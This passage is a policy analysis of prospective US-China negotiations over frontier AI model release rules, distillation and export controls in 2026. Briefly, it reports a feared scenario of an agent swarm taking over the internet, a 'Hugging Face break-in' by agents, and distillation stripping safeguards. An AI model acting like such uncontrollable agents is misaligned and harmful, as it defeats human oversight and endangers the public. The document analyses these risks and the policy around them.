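But other Chinese authorities have been warning people away from American models. Besides the industry ministry's warning, China's national vulnerability database classified a flaw in Claude as a planted backdoor, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model, according to Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS. The dispute had a real basis, since a developer had found code in Claude Code that detected whether a user was in China or linked to a Chinese AI lab, according to The News International's *China may restrict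 access to its most advanced AI models*. Anthropic said it had added the code in March to combat distillation and would remove it.

Access also carries a security risk. Wu Xinbo, who directs Fudan's Center for American Studies, told Bloomberg that China worries about American AI companies collecting customers' data and sharing it with the US government or military. A Chinese bank that asked Mythos to examine its systems would send a description of its weaknesses to an American company.

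Beijing has also turned down American technology that it could have had. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in December 2025, Khalid writes, Beijing told customs officers not to let them in and told companies to pause their orders. The comparison is imperfect because China was protecting its own chipmakers, whereas using Mythos for defence for a few months would not threaten Chinese AI developers much. Still, China may have its own model of this kind by the winter, so American access becomes less valuable every month. Beijing probably wants the option of using American models for defence, but it does not want Chinese companies to depend on them.

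### Standards written by American companies

AI companies wrote the first release rules, and governments have borrowed from them. A test that Anthropic or OpenAI designs for its own models could end up in an American law and later in an international agreement. Chinese developers would then have to pass tests that their competitors had written and already knew how to pass.

Chinese developers could lose customers because of American release rules. Under MacCarthy's proposal for certifying foreign open models, for example, they would have to pass American tests before sites such as Hugging Face could host their models.

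Yuyuan Tantian made this objection directly, calling US proposals an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies". *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, which Anthropic published in May, argues that democracies must lead in AI and can shape its rules and norms. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily replied with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), which singled out the scenario in which the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules.

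Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University develop the argument in more detail in CGAIG's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They examine a June essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a threshold of computing power. They argue that Anthropic already pays for such tests, so the rule would cost it little while burdening start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They also object that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only in "domestic use", which leaves the United States free to use them abroad.

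Yao and Guo make a fair point about weapons. Whether their point about costs holds depends on the threshold. With California's threshold of 10^26 operations, the rule would probably not have covered any Chinese model released by late October. It would also have spared most of the small developers Yao and Guo worry about.

Similar doubts come up in unofficial talks between the two countries' experts, according to a participant's account in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article from May. Some Chinese experts ask why the United States keeps trying to lead on AI safety when it has no basic federal AI law and China has a fairly complete system. The Americans reply that California's SB 53 and existing consumer-protection law already apply to AI. Some Chinese observers also see a pattern in which Washington seeks guardrails when its technological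 lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large.

The distrust extends to people who build the models. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in a widely read blog post in September that everyone should have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of his post.

China's own AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists most of the risks that American companies test for. Beijing objects much less to the content of the standards than to who writes them and what Washington might add in the name of safety, such as limits on chips or distillation. This is why it demands to draw the line between security and competition jointly with Washington.

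Washington would struggle to meet the other demand, for proof that American companies face the same rules. It has withheld its testing framework even from the American public. The outside audits promised in the White House Accord would provide only part of that proof, because they are voluntary.

### Slowing the leader

A rule that delays American releases could help Chinese companies by giving their models less competition while an American one is under review and their developers more time to catch up. The Geopolitechs article gives this as a reason for Washington to want similar reviews in China, so that the United States would not be the only country slowing its releases. When the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June, Fortune (2026) suggested that the decision could give a big boost to open models, including those of DeepSeek and Moonshot.

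The best test of this motive came on 12 September, when Amodei himself proposed a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it, but he did not ask them to stop training models. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

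Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China".

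In the same essay he called for keeping China behind by maintaining restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes his view that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible".

Beijing rejected Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's essay calling for curbs on China's AI development within two days of its publication. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Global Times editorial also accused Amodei of seeking to curb China through "technological barriers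 and regulatory monopolies", according to a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, because he thought it could let China overtake the United States.

Beijing may have mainly wanted to slow American companies even though it did not welcome Amodei's first two steps, which required nothing of China. He had presented them together with chip controls and a promise to preserve the American lead, so Beijing could not easily praise the steps and ignore the rest. Chinese praise might also have hurt the proposal in Washington, where Trump was already arguing that a slowdown would help China.

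The response discusses a slowdown that covers both countries in more detail. If China is six to nine months behind and both countries stop for a year, China will still be six to nine months behind when they start again, whereas it could catch up if only the Americans stopped. A country that is behind therefore has good reason to reject a joint pause. CGAIG had made a related argument in June about an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated pause, warning that the proposal would raise barriers to new competitors and prolong Anthropic's advantage.

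Kendra Schaefer similarly says on the Trivium China Podcast that she thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also says that Beijing has objected to measures that could limit its ability to catch up.

Beijing would probably be glad if only the United States slowed down, but there is little sign that it is pursuing this through release rules. Such rules would be a poor way to slow American development because they do not stop work inside the companies. China's gain would be mostly commercial, and that would disappear if Washington insisted on the same delays for Chinese models.

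### Learning what American models can do

American negotiators could not discuss release rules for long without explaining which abilities worry them, how they test for those abilities and what result should delay a release. Chinese officials could learn from these explanations which attacks to prepare for and how far their own models trail the strongest unreleased American ones.

Information about what the leading closed models can do has become harder to get since CAISI stopped publishing its assessments. It also has a new use in China, because DeepSeek needs it to apply its December release policy.

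No Chinese official is known to have asked for American test results, so the case for this motive rests on inference. The best indirect evidence is that some Chinese experts, according to Geopolitechs, worry that joint evaluations could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies and on sensitive industrial or government data. They would probably regard any inspection of a model's weights, code or training data as crossing a red line. Presumably they also see that China could use joint testing to spy on the United States.

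That fear also limits what Beijing could ask for, because Washington would expect similar access in return and Chinese companies have their own secrets to protect. Beijing can already get much of the information without talks, since American companies publish long reports on their models and people in China can use the public versions through proxies. Talks could add the most information about restricted models and those still in internal use, which Washington has the most reason to keep secret.

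### Why China has to negotiate

The European Union can impose rules on American developers because they sell their models there. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and companies that break the rules risk fines. OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially offer their models in China, so China's filing rules give its regulator no control over Claude or ChatGPT.

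Beijing also has little power to punish these companies. Bloomberg's sources said in August that Chinese officials were drawing up possible responses, including sanctions and listing American developers as restricted entities, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. But Anthropic has no business in China, so such measures would probably have little immediate effect on it.

The EU's AI Act sets conditions for models that companies choose to sell in Europe, but it cannot make companies sell them there. The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos because Anthropic included it, and European customers lost Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. When a model is restricted, the EU, like China, depends on decisions made in the United States, though as a US partner it has a much better chance of being included.

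China has more leverage over the US government than over the companies. In June it imposed export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon listed Alibaba and the carmaker BYD as supporting the Chinese military. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Bloomberg that the American AI boom also relies on Chinese components for data centres. Such pressure can get Washington to negotiate, but it is a clumsy way to change something as specific as a hold period, and using it could endanger the trade truce.

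A bargain with Washington would also have drawbacks for Beijing. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese analysts fear a two-country framework would weaken China's case for governing AI through the United Nations and its claim to speak for developing countries. Many also doubt that an American promise would last. They argue that Congress or a later president could undo it, and that Washington could then use China's commitments to accuse China of not complying.

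## What the US could gain and what it can promise

Chinese doubts about American promises have some basis in law. A president does not own the models, and Congress has not passed a licensing law, so he can offer only what his existing powers allow. He would also have to want a deal, and American officials and experts disagree about whether he should.

### The case for talking

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the simplest reason for the US to negotiate, which is to keep powerful AI models away from "non-state actors". During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for doing this, according to Avcioglu's *US can hold AI talks with China* (2026). His department was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch their vulnerabilities, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails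 to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, is sceptical of almost everything Washington might negotiate with Beijing on AI. But in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that both countries have an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous abilities, because a terrorist who used one to build a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe in either. He doubts only that Beijing would act on that interest now.

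An American rule alone can't keep advanced AI capabilities from criminals. If Anthropic restricts a model and a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equally strong one six to nine months later, criminals can get the same capabilities by waiting. Washington would therefore gain most from an equivalent limit on Chinese open weights. In September, 29 House Democrats led by Gregory Meeks asked the administration to discuss with China the spread of advanced AI to third parties (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

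It is unclear how much Washington should concede for such a limit. Beijing has already drafted export controls on model weights for its own reasons, and it may hold back a dangerous Chinese model without a deal. But the draft rules would automatically license open releases, so Washington would be asking China's Commerce Ministry to use a power it currently plans to waive.

Some supporters of talks would leave model release rules off the agenda. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation, that excludes export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Such talks would be easier to hold, but they would leave out the concession Washington has most reason to want.

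In July, former US officials gave another reason for talks, that they help the US learn about Chinese AI. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said talks show where China is going and where it succeeds or fails. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also quotes her asking whether the United States wants to lose its ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese experts fear this use of joint testing, and a Chinese delegation that expects it will bring little worth learning.

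The US could probably learn something about how to test models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment points out that Shanghai AI Lab has its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called its results similar to his company's. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he suggests that the two sides compare how they organise red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave.

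Shared rules could also make it easier for companies to be cautious, since a company that holds a model back keeps more of its advantage if Chinese developers also wait. Seventeen Democratic senators went further in September and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

Equal delays would hurt American companies more, though. An American company that sells access would lose a month's revenue from its newest model, while a Chinese company that gives its weights away would lose mainly influence and users, some of whom it could win back later. A shared hold period would reduce the American companies' disadvantage without removing it.

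Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the general case in January, before Claude Mythos Preview existed, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). He argued that neither country should race ahead without engaging the other on the grave security risks. He does not think Beijing will be easy to persuade, and told the Los Angeles Times in May that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

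### The case against

The main evidence of Chinese bad faith is the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024. By McGuire's account, Washington sent technical experts who described the greatest shared risks, and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a similar account. McGuire adds that China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States and has a poor record of keeping its commitments. He expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as arms control, and thinks nobody could verify such a limit.

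McGuire wants Washington to widen its lead before negotiating a deal. He estimated in May that China was eight months behind and that much tighter export controls could extend the gap to 18 or 24 months. He thinks Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept a deal in return for modest limits on it, and would comply for fear of being caught. Until then, he would allow only a narrow dialogue on safety.

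Singer replies that China has changed since Geneva and that its experts now take the most extreme risks seriously. Supporters of talks can also cite the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire thinks this is a poor precedent because no other military use of AI is so easy to give up.

The history of nuclear weapons also supports the opposite of McGuire's conclusion. China Books Review's *Before parity* compares China to the Soviet Union and predicts that credible talks on control won't happen until Beijing has comparable abilities. If that is right, a wider American lead would postpone a deal. McGuire's strategy may also take more time than Washington has. A Chinese model with Mythos Preview's skills could arrive this winter, and tighter chip controls would do little to stop a model already in training.

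Many in Washington fear that the US will lose its lead in AI. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race. The newspaper also reports that in earlier negotiations Beijing repeatedly stressed how far behind it was and obtained easier terms. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China has chosen to stay out of the race for the most general AI and attributes its position to a shortage of computing power.

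Bessent said in May that the two governments could have productive talks because the United States was ahead, and that the US would write its own best practices and values into the protocol and then spread them to the world. That is a poor offer to Beijing, which objects to standards that Americans write alone. A rule that applied only to release would threaten the US lead less than a pause in development would, since companies could continue their internal work.

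Trump objects to outside control. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence" exactly where it was and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Bessent had proposed an incident notification system to China that same week.

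Trump strongly prefers to leave things alone, but his position is not fixed. Returning from Beijing in May, he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to Tech Times. Still, a reciprocal rule would give Beijing some influence over when Americans get a model, however it is worded.

Talks could also reveal too much about American models. Singer proposes that officials plan the discussions with the companies and keep secret the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data, along with any specialised knowledge, such as in biology, that could increase the danger. These limits would protect the details of a test, but a shared rule for release would still need a threshold that both sides could read, and the American threshold is classified.

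### The dispute over distillation

Distillation makes all of this harder because any customer could use a model's outputs to copy it. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also warned that distillation can strip out a model's safeguards. The Los Angeles Times noted that his memo did not accuse Beijing of approving the activity.

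In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of their distillation of US models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

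CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the six companies allegedly exchanged millions of messages with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok starting in late 2024, spreading requests over many accounts, cloud services and resellers to hide their origin. The agencies accused DeepSeek of using four versions of Claude and five of ChatGPT, among other models. They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

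China denied it the next day. The Commerce Ministry said the accusation had no basis in fact or law, and that distillation was a neutral method used by developers everywhere, including American companies that distil Chinese models. The ministry also complained of "unfair terms" in American user agreements, such as broad geographic restrictions (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It offered constructive talks but threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

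The Chinese reply is more convincing in defending distillation as a method than in addressing the specific allegations. The American agencies themselves recognise distillation as a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, and they object to its scale, its purpose and the evasion of restrictions. The ministry did not answer the specific claims about accounts and resellers. But the dispute does not establish how much copying contributed to the Chinese models. Fable 5, for example, was on sale for only about 18 days before Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it probably influenced no more than the last stage of K3's training.

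If Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models, Washington has a reason to release those models later, to fewer people and with stricter identity checks. Beijing has a reason to want the geographic restrictions lifted, although the ministry's complaint did not ask Washington to change them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants laws that restrict China's access to technology through distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed a bill to set up a process for deterring model theft, according to the select committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*.

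Distillation also makes it harder to tell what a hold period is for. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't access, so a delay protects the American lead as well as the public. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that, without distillation, the lead might be far longer than seven months. An American official who believed that would want long restricted releases even for a harmless model, and Chinese officials would have grounds to suspect any safety argument for a restricted release.

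### What a president can commit to

A president can make a promise to another government in several forms, which differ more in how they bind Americans than in how they bind the other country.

| Form | Who must consent | Can US courts enforce it? | Can a successor drop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten understanding | The president | No | Yes, and can dispute what it was |
| Political commitment, such as a joint statement | The president | No | Yes, at a diplomatic cost |
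| Executive agreement | The president, if his existing powers cover it; otherwise Congress | Sometimes, if the president's powers or a statute support it | Usually, though any law that Congress passed to carry it out remains |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | Only if its terms apply directly or Congress passes a law | In practice yes, though any such law remains |

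The two governments have already used the weakest form of promise. Bessent told CNBC in November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their meeting mentioned it, according to VOA. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was a political commitment, as was the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Trump left in 2018.

A president may be able to end a treaty without the Senate's consent. When President Carter recognised Beijing, he gave notice to end the American defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. Members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. Presidents have since withdrawn from other treaties. An American statute would give Beijing more assurance, because the next president could not repeal it alone.

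The president has little to trade on releases under the voluntary framework of June. He can offer to exchange testing methods, to warn Beijing before a major release, or to ask companies to delay one. He can't promise a delay, because the framework lets companies decline. OpenAI did delay GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so an offer to ask would have some value, but Beijing would be relying on the companies' willingness to comply.

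Export controls give the president a firmer basis for promises. The June letter to Anthropic showed that the Commerce Department can stop foreign access to a model within hours, though its legal authority remains in dispute. The president could therefore promise to use that power against a dangerous model, or promise not to cut off foreign users.

Neither promise would meet Beijing's main concerns. A ban on foreign users would leave the model with the NSA and take it from Chinese defenders. A promise not to block Chinese users would not oblige Anthropic to serve them, since the company itself bans them and export law lets the Commerce Department forbid sales but not order them.

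A hold that bound every American developer at home would almost certainly need an act of Congress. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, only to require reports. The seventeen senators who wrote to Trump in September want a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models, with technical means to verify it. Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their letter.

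### Free speech and antitrust

Even with a statute, the First Amendment would limit what Washington could promise. Courts are hostile to rules that require the government's permission before someone publishes. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring an export licence to post encryption source code was an unlawful restraint of this kind, though the full court withdrew the opinion before rehearing the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

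Model weights are a harder case than source code, because people exchange code partly to read it and don't read a model's two trillion numbers. A developer would still have a serious argument against a rule that stopped it from publishing weights. The government would be in a stronger position if the rule included a short deadline and quick review by a judge, as the Supreme Court required of film censors in 1965. A fixed 30-day hold would therefore be easier to defend than a licence requirement that let an agency leave applications unanswered.

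An American ban on downloading Chinese weights would raise a similar problem, since the Court also ruled in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. An agreement with Beijing would not help the government in either case, because a treaty can't override the Bill of Rights.

Antitrust law matters if companies, rather than the government, make the promise. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

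Public statements in favour of a slowdown are weak evidence of an agreement, since competitors can hold the same opinion without having made a deal. A shared release date would be much stronger evidence. Encouragement from officials would not necessarily protect the companies from antitrust liability, as the Supreme Court made clear in a 1940 price-fixing case against oil companies.

A hold period that American AI companies agreed among themselves at Bessent's request would carry an antitrust risk, whereas a delay that a law imposed on each of them would not. Steelmakers faced a similar risk around 1970, when the State Department persuaded Japanese and European producers to limit their shipments to the United States and a consumer group sued. An appeals court ruled in 1974 that the president could seek such voluntary promises without Congress, but it did not decide whether they broke antitrust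 law. Congress then gave the steelmakers immunity by statute.

### Bargaining at home and abroad

The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) that a negotiator bargains at two levels at once, with the foreign government and with the groups at home whose support the deal needs. He called the set of agreements those groups would accept the country's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap. The groups that must accept a deal include any that can stop it from working, even if they have no formal vote.

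A small win-set can help a negotiator. If everyone knows that Congress would reject a concession, Bessent can refuse it without seeming stubborn. But if both sides have small win-sets, the two may not overlap. Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its word, from involuntary defection, in which it can't get its own side to carry out the deal.

Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg, but Singer and McGuire reject any trade of chips for safety. For years American officials held that national security export controls were not negotiable, but Trump departed from that position, according to Lawfare. His administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, reversed the ban within months, and in December allowed sales of the far more powerful H200. These decisions make a US refusal to discuss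 chips less convincing.

Members of Congress are trying to limit the president's freedom to decide on AI chip exports to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by senators of both parties (Senate Banking Committee, *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026), would give Congress a part in those decisions, according to an article on Sen. Jim Banks's website (2026). A House bill backed by Raja Krishnamoorthi would require Congress to approve exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to Capitol Releases.

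Republican leaders agreed to attach AI OVERWATCH and two related bills to the annual defence bill, but the defence bill was stuck until after the November elections. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that most of the AI industry is lobbying against the three bills, with Anthropic a notable exception. The bills cover chips and chipmaking equipment, so a president could still negotiate over model releases but would find it harder to offer chips in return.

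*Before parity* proposes that when a new AI model crosses a defined threshold above the current state of the art, its developer observe a "defensive catch-up period". To apply Putnam's model to this proposal, suppose the period lasts 30 days in both countries, during which only vetted domestic defenders may use the AI model and nobody may publish its weights. Suppose also that the two presidents announce it as a political commitment.

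Trump has already accepted 30 days of government access in the June order. The leading companies have voluntarily held models back for longer than that, so most could probably accept the delay if their competitors faced it too. Congress would not have to vote, and opponents of Chinese access would have little to attack, because no Chinese user would get early access. This version probably falls within the American win-set, as long as Trump can present it as an American practice that China has adopted.

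Beijing would have less reason to accept. It would have to restrain its open-weight developers in return for a delay that American companies often observe anyway, and the NSA could use the new model during that delay. Chinese officials would probably ask for more. Early access for Chinese banks would satisfy those officials, but the risk of distillation would reduce support for the deal in Washington. Offering chips would reduce that support even further.

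An agreement to warn each other early about software flaws might win domestic approval in both countries. American companies would report the flaws their models found in software that Chinese banks and utilities use, without giving anyone in China the models. Chinese developers would do the same for American software. The NSA would likely oppose the agreement because it exploits such flaws, and its objections would reach the president in secret.

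Either side could still break the deal involuntarily. A Chinese start-up could publish a model's weights before officials noticed that the model had crossed the threshold. In the United States, a company that had never joined the voluntary framework could put a covered model on sale on the tenth day. The Commerce Department could order the company to cut off foreign users, but Americans could keep using the model, and Beijing could reasonably say that Washington had broken the deal.

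## What the two governments have discussed and agreed

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. No known text from their talks commits either government to a rule for releasing models. They came closest to the subject on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release. The only evidence for some of the other reported agreements is what American officials told journalists.

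### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and the Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese one. Afterwards, the American government said that the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and that it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese government, in its account, stressed its objection to American restrictions on China's AI industry, which in practice meant the export controls on chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

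In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the best documented of the two countries' understandings on AI, because both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting in nearly the same words. It does not apply to commercial models, and neither government offered a way to check the other's compliance.

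### Beijing, May 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Bessent described an outcome that would have affected releases: the protocol for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. A criminal group can get a model by signing up for a public service, downloading the model's weights or stealing it. The first two depend on the developer's release decisions, so such a protocol would have to cover who may use a model and whether its developer may publish the weights.

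China confirmed much less. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. The two sides publicly agreed to nothing beyond that dialogue. Guo did not mention a protocol or non-state actors in the remarks Xinhua reported. Bessent probably did not invent the subject of non-state actors, since the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

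Four months later, work on the protocol had apparently not begun. On 21 September Bessent told CNBC that "we want to start discussing protocols" so that both sides could agree on the main dangers, as reported in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

### New York, 20 September

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi arrived in the United States for a state visit. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*, Washington proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of national security incidents. Bessent said he also wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue for that purpose, and a working group continued the discussion the next day.

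Bessent named uncontrollable AI agents and non-state hackers as examples of shared threats. He also raised the possible spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A release rule would try to reduce these dangers. However, in the same CNBC interview, he blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in and said of the AI companies that "They can slow down anytime they want to". He evidently regarded the timing of new models as the companies' responsibility, and none of his reported remarks suggest that he discussed a timetable with He.

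A spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 28 September the ministry added that He and Bessent would lead the dialogue and that they had exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI, as Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports. The Chinese accounts are consistent with Bessent's, but they don't list any specific dangers.

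### The Washington summit

During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments published separate texts setting out the results. The American text is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese text, a list of eight results, appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

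| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

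The two passages are worded so similarly that the negotiators almost certainly agreed on the text together. These passages are the firmest result of the 2026 talks, but they require very little. A government can keep a promise to exchange views by attending a meeting, and neither passage mentions testing, release, open weights or access to models.

The purpose of the incident channel is also unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough or what each government would tell the other. If "incident" has its usual meaning of something that has already gone wrong, Washington would not have to warn Beijing before an American company released a model with strong hacking skills, though it could choose to. The channel is separate from the two militaries' crisis communications,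 for which they promised a memorandum "as soon as possible".

The name of the dialogue shows why it is safer to read both governments' texts. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the Chinese text kept the ordinary term. The name matters little, but the White House reported an agreement on something that Beijing treated as a courtesy, and it could do the same with a more important point.

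The leaders were further apart than their officials. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries. Trump had opposed any change in a post earlier that day. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, although analysts told the network that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

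### Bessent's statement of 10 November

In November Bessent brought up testing models before release, a subject absent from the September passages on AI. Speaking in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, he said that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that the American side expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, which quotes his prepared remarks. He expected a similar exchange on keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

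Bessent's statement links model releases to the talks more directly than any other known official statement, but he worded it cautiously. He described what Washington expected to happen, without claiming that China had agreed to it. In an exchange of practices, each side explains what it does and neither has to change anything. The phrase "before their release" describes when the testing takes place, but it doesn't require a company to run the tests, wait for the results or hold back a model that does badly.

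Neither government has promised anything about model releases, so the exchange would not restrict them even if it went as well as Bessent could hope. An American official could explain how testers spend two weeks trying to get past a model's safeguards, and a Chinese official could explain how the internet regulator queries a chatbot before its public launch. Even if each found the other's methods useful, an American company could still put an untested model on sale the next day, and a Chinese company could publish the weights of another.

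Bessent's statement concerns only one of the six parts of a release rule, testing, and within that only the methods. Two governments could share all their testing methods and still disagree about which results make a model too dangerous to release.

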